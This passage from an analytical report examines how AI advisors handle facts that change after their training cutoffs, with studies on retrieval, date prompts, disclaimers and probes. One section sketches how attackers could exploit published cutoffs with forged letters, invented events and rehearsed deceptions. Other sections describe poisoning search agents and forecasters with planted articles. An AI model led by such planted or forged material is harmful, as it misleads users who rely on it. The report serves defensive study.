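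They also tested whether contradictions can reveal shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", both have made a mistake. But if they accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check finds nothing. The check will often miss outdated beliefs for this reason, because a model that accepts that a former minister is still in office will also reject the statement that she has left.

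Law provides a more direct test, because new rulings make old answers wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, without web access. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, although agreement is more likely when only two or three fail. A majority vote was right on 84% of questions, below the best single model's 91%, though at least one model was right on 98%. Only one model correctly answered a question about a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to the models' training cutoffs. Most of the other very hard questions had different causes, such as ambiguous wording or a missing document.

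Models may be more likely to all fail on the same question when they write their own answers, as advisors do. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, found almost no multiple-choice questions that every model got wrong. On open-ended mathematics, code and science questions, it found 2.5 to 8.3 times as many of these shared failures as the correlations between pairs of models implied. Using better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more correlated errors.

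None of these studies measures outdated beliefs separately, and one earlier result points the other way. In Hossain and colleagues' office-holder experiment, the same fact hardly ever produced a conflict in all four models. Models may therefore differ in which old facts they keep, but all know nothing of events after their cutoffs. If so, a second model with a later cutoff is a more useful check on recent events than one with the same cutoff. Asking the same model again is a poor check either way, because every copy has the same weights.

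Mistakes can also enter the sources that models search. The AI Report's *AI Chatbots Show Mixed Accuracy on Breaking News Events*, a web summary of WIRED's test, says the magazine used a "fabricated scenario" about Maduro. *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News* (2026), a blog post on the same test, calls Maduro's capture a "fictional event". A chatbot that retrieved both pages could treat them as two independent reports that the capture never happened.

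### Stubbornness and suggestibility

Developers have good reason to train models to resist false premises, since users often include them in questions. In the calculation, such training raises the prior for "the user is mistaken or lying". If it raises that prior for every surprising claim, the same limit will apply to true news from a user as to a hoax. This may have contributed to Gemini's suspicion of Karpathy, though his account isn't enough to confirm it.

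Models can also be too easily persuaded, as when GPT-5 accepted the false premises in Suzgun and colleagues' audit. Analysts in 1973 did not share this fault, since repeated warnings failed to change their minds. An advisor can have both faults, denying a real event that contradicts its stored knowledge and accepting an invented detail about which it has no information. Making it more or less likely to accept users' claims in general would not fix both, so it needs to weigh the age of its own information and the reliability of the source.

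### An adversary who knows the cutoff

Egypt and Syria planned their attack around what Israel already believed. They moved troops under cover of training, so reports of troop movements were about as likely in an exercise as before an attack, which brought the likelihood ratio close to 1. They had to work out how Israeli officers would interpret the movements.

An adversary of an AI advisor has an easier task, because developers publish their models' cutoffs. A fraudster could forge a letter from a minister who lost her post after the cutoff. The letter would match the model's stored knowledge, while a genuine letter from her successor might look suspicious. The fraudster could also invent an event from after the cutoff, which stored knowledge cannot contradict. A government that wanted to hide a real event could circulate crude fake reports of it, so that advisors mistook the true reports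 for part of the hoax.

These methods exploit different faults, so making a model harder to persuade would protect it against invented events but could leave it more exposed to the dismissed minister's letter.

The ease of rerunning a model helps attackers as well as investigators. Sadat could not rehearse his deception on Zeira, but a fraudster can try a hundred versions of a letter on the same model that a bank uses and send only the one that works. That letter may then work on every other firm that relies on the model. None of the chatbot cases described earlier involved such an attacker, so this danger is inferred from how models behave.

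## Trials of retrieval as a remedy

Search can supply news missing from a model's training data, and it does so well for simple facts. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested six models on 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff any developer reported. Without search, the models correctly judged only 46% to 58% of claims about these facts, excluding those they declined to judge. With search, they got 77% to 94% right. Including a date in the question can sometimes prompt a model to use a newer fact it has already stored, as in the office-holder experiment, but it cannot help with events after the cutoff.

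Retrieval requires the advisor to decide to search, find the right page, rank it above older ones, judge whether it still applies, and weigh it against stored knowledge. A mistake at any step can leave the old answer in place. Some mistakes can also make the advisor wrong where it would have been right without retrieval.

### Deciding to search

The Tow Center's repeat test suggested that ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture because it had not searched. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested when five commercial models search, although they could not reliably detect searches by two of them. They asked 200 questions about details in the news of 17 and 18 November 2025 and 200 about general knowledge.

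GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and 1% of the other questions. Mistral Small searched on 39 of 191 news questions and answered 38 of those correctly. On 90 of the remaining 152, it replied that it lacked the information, although its search tool would probably have found it.

Whether the models searched depended partly on how the question was worded. More than half of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent". On a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards searching when it is needed, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without. Many real questions have no cue. The test may also have been too easy, because it asked questions such as which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees in New Delhi, to which no model has an older answer. A model that already has an answer may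 be less likely to search.

### Finding and reading the page

Some models search but read little. The commercial model that Walters and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, searched every time it could, but in 53.6% of cases it opened no page and answered from the short extracts in the list of results. One question, with the date given as 8 August 2026, was whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna searched PayPal's site, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an old company article, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna had also put Chriss's name in its query, which probably favoured pages from his time in the job.

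When the researchers gave all six models the same fixed search results, answers from extracts alone were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. This does not prove that reading helps, since models may open more pages on some kinds of question than on others. In a more convincing test, Gemma-4-31B endorsed an outdated claim about an athlete's club in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the page itself, and in none when the researchers put the page in the prompt. The much smaller Qwen3-8B improved only from 16 of 49 cases to 8 of 49.

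Qwen3-8B's remaining errors show that a model can process a page and still give the old answer. In the failures that Walters and colleagues examined, the new club ranked higher in the network's upper layers until the old one overtook it near the end. However, the prompts in this test also stated the old club as a fact, so the model may have taken the old answer from the prompt rather than from stored knowledge.

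The strongest models now have more trouble using evidence than finding it. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 144 questions about fast-changing facts. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 49% to 70%. To sort the remaining failures, they checked whether the model had retrieved the necessary evidence, then reran it with only that evidence, and then with the other documents added back. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed most often after retrieval, mainly because conflicting documents misled them.

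### Ranking by date

Old pages stay online when new ones appear, so a search may return several versions of the same guidance. An obvious remedy is to put the newest first. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested this on 317 reversals, which are rules or recommendations that were once correct but that an official source later replaced. Of these, 87 are in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies.

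For each question, the searchable collection held one current document and two outdated ones. Ordinary search returned the document closest in meaning to the question. The alternative re-ranked the four closest documents by a fixed formula:

Score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text explicitly mentions supersession

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest.

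| Questions | Model | Error rate, correct dates: ordinary search → re-ranked | Error rate, no dates: ordinary search → re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 54.0% | 67.0% → 66.0% |
| Law | GPT-4o | 70.0% → 61.0% | 75.0% → 71.0% |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% → 56.3% | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Medicine | GPT-4o | 62.1% → 52.9% | 49.4% → 50.6% |

With correct dates, re-ranking cut the error rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, but the models still got more than half of the questions wrong. Without dates, the benefit nearly vanished. With wrong dates, re-ranking never selected the current document, so it did worse than ordinary search. This is a realistic danger because websites often change the date on a page without changing its content.

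The newest document can also be the wrong one. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini the correct evidence together with misleading documents. When the misleading documents were all outdated, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 64.6%. It fell to 55.6% when the mixture also included mostly newer pages that answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the world. Re-ranking the documents by meaning and date did not help in either case.

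Lawyers often need the old version of a law, for instance to advise on a contract signed before the law changed. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, found that when questions concerned the law before an amendment, models with web search did much better on recent questions than on older ones. The study recommends collections that keep every version of a statute with its dates.

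### Judging whether a document still applies

In their main experiment, Ahmed and colleagues tested how an outdated document affects a model that already has the right answer. They first asked each question without documents and kept the ones the model answered correctly. They then added a short outdated document, which gave a year and a recommendation, and counted how many answers became wrong.

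Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 30% of its correct answers, and Qwen2.5-7B 37%, when the document had a neutral heading and no instruction about how to use it. Telling the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge raised the rates to 66% and 75%. Also calling the document "most current" made no detectable difference. Larger models were not reliably safer. Under the instruction, Llama-3.1-70B abandoned 91% of its correct answers in medicine but only 17% in software.

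GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers (89%) after seeing one outdated document. Ahmed and colleagues do not name the prompt used in this test. It was most likely the one that described the document as "most current" and instructed the model to follow it, because they report the figure alongside results for that prompt and used the same wording throughout their behavioural tests. If so, GPT-5.5 was largely following instructions, and the 89% is a poor guide to how it treats a document it finds itself. The 30% and 37% are better evidence of a fault, though they come from much smaller models. GPT-5.5 changed fewer answers in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15).

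Given current documents, six open models corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong alone, and no correct answer became wrong. This test covered only the 87 medical questions, and the models were told to follow the document. Together with the results for outdated documents, it suggests that the models deferred to the documents more than they judged them.

To test that judgement directly, the researchers showed each model the old document for each of 50 reversals twice, once with a date when the guidance was still valid and once with a later date. The score was the share of old answers with the earlier date minus the share with the later date. A model that always switched would score 100 points, and one that ignored the date would score zero.

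| Model | Dates only | Lapse stated in a sentence | Lapse stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

Giving dates alone had little effect, but stating when the old guidance had lapsed made the two large models switch almost perfectly. A document from 2015 may still be good advice in 2026, so its date helps only if the model has information about the reversal. If the prompt gives the lapse date, the model can simply compare two dates. Activation patching supports this explanation, because the parts of the network that carried the effect also contributed to ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers.

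The practical difficulty is that someone has to record when information goes out of date. Legislatures and drug regulators often do, but old news articles seldom carry such a note.

Labelling a document as outdated did not guarantee a better answer either. In a separate prompt, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it still gave a wrong answer in 35 of 53 cases when told to follow those documents. It also labelled 39 of the 87 current documents as superseded, so its labelling was not very selective.

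Dates mattered more when a model could compare several documents. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Dates can help a model choose the newer version only if it has both. This may be why outdated documents did much less damage in this test than in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment.

### Weighing documents against stored knowledge

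Researchers were studying conflicts between documents and a model's learned knowledge before chatbots had search. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced names in passages so that the text contradicted what a model had learned. ClashEval (2024) tested whether wrong documents led models to abandon correct answers, and whether correct documents led them to fix wrong ones. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) reports that ClashEval found models followed a document more readily when their own belief was weak. Researchers have since begun to use real documents that were once true, as Ahmed and colleagues did, and to study agents that choose their own documents.

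Trials have also separated events before a model's cutoff from events after it. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) wrote true and false news passages for 3,629 questions and told the models that the passage might be incorrect. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 43% of events before its cutoff and 92% of those after it. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the rates were 34% and 81%. Trusting a fluent report of an unfamiliar event is understandable, but it means that a model's stored knowledge protects it least from false reports of recent events, for which users most need search.

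Asking models to check the passage did not solve this. One prompt told them to verify that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy and then answer from it. On events before the cutoff, o4-mini's adoption of false answers rose from 34% to 87%. The prompt also gave the passage priority, and a false passage can be clear, relevant and consistent. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages fell from 92% to 63%, mostly because it declined to answer.

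Pham and Tran argue that no fixed rule for choosing between a document and stored knowledge can work everywhere. They score a system by its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. If π is the share of documents that are right, a fixed rule scores:

S(π) = π × S(right documents) + (1 − π) × S(wrong documents)

Systems that followed the document scored roughly 70 when it was right and −60 when it was wrong. Such a system would score 57 if 90% of documents were right, but only 5 if half were. A rule that favours stored knowledge does badly when the document is right and the stored knowledge is wrong. A system also cannot use the size of the disagreement to decide which source to trust, because the disagreement is just as large when the model is wrong as when the document is.

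As in the earlier calculations, the missing quantity is a prior, here the probability π that a document is right. When Pham and Tran gave their system the true value of π, it beat the best fixed rule by up to 26 points. An advisor's developer will seldom know π, which may differ greatly between drug labels and transfer rumours. The gains also disappeared on questions where the model had no relevant knowledge, so the method offers little help with events after the cutoff.

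*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a survey from November 2026, still lists the choice of source as an open question. It recommends testing each question with true updates, plausible false updates and insufficient evidence, so that researchers can tell whether a model has become better at choosing sources or just more likely to accept any update.

### News and forecasts

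Many requests for advice concern the future, so no document contains the answer. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 150 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets, 25 in each of six categories. Each model answered every question once without news and once with up to ten extracts from articles published before the question opened. The table gives average accuracy across the four models.

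| Category | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 64% to 62%. With 25 questions per category, one question changes a model's category score by four points, so the smaller differences mean little. DeepSeek-R1's fall from 68% to 40% on entertainment is less likely to be chance. GPT-5 did no worse with news in any category and got 99 questions right instead of 94. This might mean that stronger models use news better, but the gain is small.

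The models' written reasoning suggests how news misled them. One model correctly rated it unlikely that the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June 2025, then reversed its forecast after reading about record highs. Karkar and Chopra call this recency bias. In another case, a model correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, but it treated a rumour as a decision and reversed its forecast after reading headlines that tariffs were likely to rise to that level.

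In these errors, the model gives too much weight to a few recent reports and too little to how often such things happen, which is the reverse of relying on a stale prior.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found a similar weakness on a larger scale. They gave 500 questions with known outcomes to three forecasting systems built on models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The systems could search 17.4 million news articles but saw only those collected before each forecast date. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

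Even genuine news made the forecasts less accurate. One system, which used Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.159 without news and 0.250 with it (lower is better). News made it slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, but raised its average forecast from 33% to 49%, though only 15% of the events happened. The system seems to have treated coverage of a possibility as evidence for it. A prompt that stressed base rates, together with stricter selection of articles, improved the score to 0.184, which was still worse than the 0.127 it would have scored by always forecasting 15%.

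Lu and Zhang then added articles that a language model had written to support a chosen answer, true or not. In one system, a single article supporting "yes" raised 56% of the forecasts that had been below 50% to above 50%. In the two Qwen-based systems, five articles supporting the opposite of the system's own forecast reversed 69% to 73% of forecasts, 46 to 50 percentage points more than five neutral articles on the same subject. In the system with the base-rate prompt, the Brier score worsened from 0.184 to 0.372. The claimed publisher made no difference. Forecasting from each article separately and taking the median reduced the effect, but none of the three defences the researchers tried remained effective once the attacker adapted. Larger models may be harder to sway, and the researchers placed the articles directly in the collection instead of publishing them, so these are not rates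 to expect on the open web.

The planted articles seemed to corroborate one another because they agreed, but they had a single author and should have counted as one report.

### Training models to use sources

Developers can also try to train better habits into search agents, usually through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives rewards for good results. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) found that the usual reward makes some problems worse. Its questions came from Wikipedia, and the passage containing the answer was always available. Adding eight paraphrased copies of a false claim overturned 58% to 73% of previously correct answers. One widely used search agent followed the copies more often than the model it was trained from did.

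The copies worked mainly by filling the top search results, after which the agents stopped looking. Agents followed eight copies in 25% to 34% of cases if they had read the original source, and in 70% to 85% if they had not. Filtering the retrieved documents cannot fix this if the original is not among them.

Yang, Zeng and Li therefore trained agents to keep searching until they reached the original source, and changed the reward for the final answer. A correct answer supported by the source earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer costs λ points. If the agent's probability of being right is p, answering pays only when:

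p − (1 − p)λ > 0, which means p > λ / (1 + λ)

When a wrong answer loses as much reward as a right answer earns (λ = 1), the agent should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. The usual reward has no penalty for wrong answers (λ = 0), so any guess is worth making. Researchers tested one model on questions after deleting the evidence needed to answer them. Training with the usual reward cut the share of these questions it declined from 47% to between 3% and 14%.

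The new training reduced the share of answers overturned by eight copies to between 29% and 31%. The agents still reached the original source in only about a quarter of runs with eight copies, so part of the improvement probably came from declining to answer more often. Declining more often is an improvement in an advisor if its user can consult another source.

*SOAR* (2026) describes another training method, which teaches an agent to separate what it recalls from what it has found and rewards claims that match their stated source. This could help a user see when an answer rests on old knowledge. Most of the training and testing used a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and the paper leaves deliberate misinformation and conflicting web sources to future work.

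Other researchers train models to search less. A model with 7 billion parameters trained with the method in *SAAS* (2026) searched on 46% of the questions it could answer without searching, compared with nearly 100% for two other trained agents. This saves time and money. However, a model may learn to skip a search because its stored answer was right during training, and keep skipping it after the fact has changed. Question sets with fixed answers are a poor test of that risk.

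### Errors removed and errors added

Retrieval largely fixes ignorance of simple facts, as long as the model searches and reads the page. It helps less when a model doesn't realize how much time has passed. A search can show the model that years have gone by, as it did for Gemini 3, but a model that assumes its stored answer is current may never search. Models can also reject the evidence they retrieve. In February 2026, Gemini had search results and still suspected a simulation.

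The new errors come from relying too much on retrieved documents. An outdated guideline, a rumour or a set of copied claims can replace a correct answer, and the citation makes the error look well supported.

Whether retrieval helps depends on how much has changed since the model's cutoff. Suppose a model can answer 100 questions correctly as of its cutoff, 10 of the answers have since changed, and search corrects 9 of those. For one in ten of the other 90, search returns only a misleading document, and the model follows it a third of the time, which spoils three answers. If only one answer had changed, the same search would correct about one and still spoil about three. Retrieval is therefore most useful for older models and fast-moving subjects. When a recently trained model answers a settled question, search is more likely to spoil a correct answer than to fix an outdated one.

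## Trials of dates, warnings and stated uncertainty

Searching takes time and money on every question and can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Some other remedies need only a few added words. A developer can tell the model the date, list recent facts in its standing instructions, or have it warn users about its cutoff or express less confidence about things that change.

### The position of the date

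On 1 July 2025 Vietnam cut its 63 provinces to 34, abolished its districts and replaced 10,035 wards with 3,321. *ViAdminShift* tested 67 models on this reform. When the question mentioned the reform, at least 20 of them could give the right new province for at least half of a set of old addresses. Without that mention, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of cases.

The researchers then gave some of these models a date after the reform, placing it in different parts of the input. The table shows how often the models named only the old province.

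| Where the date appeared | Reasoning | Answers naming only the old province |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Off | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models |
| An earlier message or the result of a date tool | Off | 69–99% |
| The question ("As of …") | Off | 10–86% for seven of eight models, 1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| The question ("As of …") | On | 0% for seven of eight models, 31% for Muse-Glimmer |

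A date in the question specifies the period being asked about, whereas a date in the standing instructions gives only the current day, which the model still has to connect with the question. Models didn't always make that connection, even with reasoning. GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 named only the old province in 70% to 78% of cases when they reasoned with the date in their instructions.

Offering the models a tool that returns the date made little difference, because five of the six never called it. The sixth, GPT-6 Luna, called it for 29% of the questions but still gave the old province each time.

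The date tests used only 80 addresses and a single run each, and the researchers designed them after seeing their first results. The old province is also a defensible answer when a question names a district that no longer exists. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 seem to have read such questions as asking about the old province, because they gave the new province first in 85% to 93% of cases when the question used a ward's new name. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province in 82% of cases.

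Software could automatically add "As of" and today's date to every question. However, adding a date lowered the accuracy of Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 by about 20 points on wards whose province had not changed. Both models wrongly placed some of these wards in a neighbouring province, apparently because the date led them to answer as if the province had changed.

### Dates that users don't see

Many models receive a date without the user's knowledge. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examined six open-weight models whose software adds a date to each conversation. For five of them, the date comes from the computer's clock. In the Granite and Mistral families, a developer's own instructions replace the text that contains the date, so a firm could remove the date from its advisor without noticing.

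A date can also affect answers that have nothing to do with time. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same questions with different dates from 2024 in the instructions. A model's accuracy differed between its best and worst dates by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics. These gaps look large partly because they compare the extremes of a whole year. No date was consistently better, and in one model examined more closely, rewording the instructions caused about as much variation. Researchers therefore have good reason to fix the date when comparing models, though the result does little to justify withholding it from an advisor.

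### Developers' standing instructions

Anthropic publishes much of what it tells Claude about time. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model's reliable cutoff as the end of May 2026 and supplies the current date. It tells Claude to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would if talking to someone from the current date. When a user asks who holds an office, Claude should give its latest information, note that it may be outdated and suggest a web search. If a user reports an event after the cutoff that Claude can't check, Claude should neither confirm nor deny it.

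This last rule would have prevented a reply like ChatGPT's "That didn't happen". But strict neutrality ignores evidence, since a user's detailed report of an election result usually makes it more likely that the result is real. An advisor could say that it can't confirm the report and still work out what would follow if it were true.

The instructions also contain facts that Anthropic has added by hand. They mention the 2026 suspension of two Claude models and tell Claude not to recommend an eating disorder helpline because it has closed. According to Willison, a programmer who tracks these texts, the instructions for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025, because the model would otherwise have denied it. Anthropic dropped the sentence for Claude 4.7, which had a later cutoff.

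Adding facts by hand works for a few important facts that many users will ask about. It would work poorly for the Vietnamese reform, which changed thousands of facts in one day. The added facts can also become outdated, so someone has to keep checking them.

Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that these instructions apply to the company's own apps and not to the developer interface, through which other firms build products. A bank that builds an advisor on Claude therefore has to write its own instructions about dates. *ViAdminShift* also used the Claude models through this interface, so its results don't show how well Anthropic's wording works. *System prompts* adds that the published text is the version for some chats with web search turned off. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 describes further blocks of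 instructions that do not appear in the published text.

### Stated cutoffs and blanket disclaimers

A model can give its cutoff accurately only if someone has told it the date. When asked, GPT-OSS-120B gave a cutoff two years too early. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* found the opposite error in Llama-3.3-70B. The model claimed to know financial facts up to early 2023, but its accuracy fell to chance on facts from after the second quarter of 2021.

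Developers' published cutoffs can be much more accurate. *FinCutBench* (2026), which also tests financial knowledge, found that those for Claude and Gemini closely matched the measured ones. For Claude Haiku 4.5, both dates were February 2025. *FinCutBench* found no explicit cutoff in the documents it examined for four Qwen models, so a firm using one of them would have to measure the cutoff itself.

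Even an accurate cutoff doesn't tell users which answers to check. A blanket disclaimer applies to everything an advisor says:

> My knowledge ends in May 2026, so some of this information may be out of date.

A flag applies to one claim and gives a reason for doubt:

> The central bank's main rate was 3.5% in May 2026. It has met four times since then, so check the current rate.

The disclaimer appears equally often with right and wrong answers, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it can't help a user tell them apart. It can still remind a user that the advisor has a cutoff, but someone who sees it every day has little reason to keep reading it. A flag is more useful if it appears more often on outdated claims than on current ones, which requires some way of telling which claims are likely to be outdated.

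Claude Fable 5.1 came close to giving such a flag in the Vietnamese test. In 70% of its answers to undated questions, it gave the old province and then mentioned the change. A person reading the whole answer would learn about the reform, but software that extracted only the first province named would record the old one.

### Predicting which facts have changed

Elbadry and colleagues tried to detect outdated answers from a model's internal states. They wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts with dated histories, covering heads of government, football and other coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners. They sorted the answers into categories, five of which matter here. The examples come from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has a cutoff of September 2022.

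| Category | Fact changed since the cutoff? | Answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | Correct | Mark Carney for the Bank of England in 2014 |
| Anachronism | No | A holder who had left before the cutoff | Toshiba as Dynabook's owner in 2020, instead of Sharp |
| Stale recall | Yes | A holder who had left before the cutoff | Thomas Tuchel as Paris Saint-Germain's coach in 2026, instead of Luis Enrique |
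| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, instead of Josh Shapiro |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on record | Slaven Bilić as NK Lokomotiva's coach in 2026 |

The researchers recorded the internal state of six chat-trained models, each with 2 to 9 billion weights, as the model began to name its answer. They trained a probe to predict from that state whether the fact had changed since the cutoff, and tested it on facts it had not seen in training. The probe was a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. They used only questions about years after the cutoff, because otherwise the probe could have relied on the year in the question.

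They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen changed fact higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes scored between 0.80 and 0.93, while methods based on the model's confidence, consistency or apparent correctness averaged 0.49 to 0.56.

A model told to warn users when it is unsure would still give many outdated answers without a warning, because nearly a third of the stale-recall answers came with less uncertainty than the median correct answer. In these cases, the model confidently named someone who had left the post before its cutoff.

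It may seem strange that a model's internal state can predict a change that happened after its training. The state could reflect signs that were already visible, such as how often a post changes hands. To test this explanation, the researchers calculated the chance of a change from past frequency alone:

P(change) = 1 − e^(−ρt)

Here ρ is the average number of changes per year before the cutoff, and t is the number of years since. If a post changed hands every four years on average, the chance of a change within two years of the cutoff is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. On facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, this calculation scored 0.71 and the probe scored 0.91. The probe must therefore use more than past frequency, but the study doesn't establish what.

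The formula is still attractive because it beat every confidence-based method and doesn't require access to the model's internal states. When the researchers simulated looking up only 20% of the questions, choosing them with the probe found 63% of the outdated answers, compared with 49% for the formula and 45% for the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer.

If an advisor gives 100 answers, 10 of them outdated, and a detector this good flags 20, about 6 of the flagged answers will be outdated (roughly 30%), compared with about 4 of the other 80 (5%). A blanket disclaimer would tell the user only that every answer has a 10% chance of being outdated.

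### Outdated answers that the probe misses

Hossain and colleagues had much less success with a similar detector, which scored only 0.47 to 0.66. The two results are compatible, because Elbadry and colleagues looked for facts that had changed after the cutoff, while Hossain and colleagues looked for conflicts between two names the model had already stored. Their detector caught only 3% to 23% of these conflicts, even at the most permissive setting they tested.

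The better probe does not solve this second problem. It correctly gives anachronisms low scores, because those facts have not changed since the cutoff. But an anachronism is still a wrong answer, and often an outdated one. In five of the six models, anachronisms outnumbered stale-recall and obsolete-current answers combined, though real users may see a different mix because the question set included many earlier years. A model that can describe the Vietnamese reform but still gives the old province makes this kind of mistake, and a flag for changes after the cutoff would not appear.

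The probe also needs access to the model's internal states, which only the developer has if the model is closed and commercial. Training it requires a list of facts that have changed since the cutoff. The probe transferred fairly well to types of fact left out of its training, with an average score of 0.82 across 18 types, but these were all posts, owners, titles and similar facts with a single recorded answer, unlike a central bank's unwritten priorities.

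### Words for probability

An advisor that can estimate the chance of a change still has to express it. Sherman Kent, whose office drafted the 1962 Cuba estimate, ran into this difficulty in 1951, when an estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65-35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official told him that he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the members of his own board what odds they had meant. They had all agreed to the wording, but their answers ranged from 20-80 to 80-20.

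In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed fixed numerical meanings for expressions of likelihood. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. "Chances about even" meant 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%. Many of his colleagues disliked the scheme, and it did not become a standard in his time.

The United States now has an official scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis. The table applies the scale to the official from the earlier calculation, who has a 2% chance of leaving office each month. The last column shows how old a model's information can be before the model should use a weaker phrase for "she is still in office".

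| Phrase in ICD 203 | Probability | Age of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Up to 2 months |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 3 to 11 months |
| Likely | 55–80% | 12 to 29 months |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 30 to 39 months |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | From 40 months |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | |

A model could follow this rule if it had the current date, its training cutoff and a rough estimate of how often the post changes hands. The rule would fail if that rate changed, for instance after a coup.

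The directive also separates likelihood, the chance that something is true, from confidence, which describes the quality of the sources and reasoning behind the judgement. Analysts must not express both in the same sentence, because "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread. An AI advisor might write that a minister is likely still in office, and then add that its confidence is low because its newest source is 15 months old. If it receives a report from this morning that she is still there, both the likelihood and its confidence should rise.

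A published scale helps only if readers have it in mind. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities*, showed 924 people statements that used the ICD 203 phrases. Without the scale, readers' interpretations matched it 32% of the time on average. Printing the range after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised the match to 66%. Putting the scale behind a link or in a box that appeared under the cursor made no substantial difference. A chatbot's warning at the bottom of the screen or on a help page may also make little difference.

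### How people react to warnings

Experiments with chatbot users suggest that the wording of a warning matters. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

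Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found less benefit. They gave 400 people an AI's advice on logic and estimation problems and tested three ways of discouraging blind trust, including a disclaimer. People relied less on wrong advice but also rejected more good advice, so they generally got no better at choosing which advice to follow. Neither experiment concerned outdated facts. Users may find "this was true in May, so check it" easier to act on than "I'm not sure", because they would know what to check, but this is a guess.

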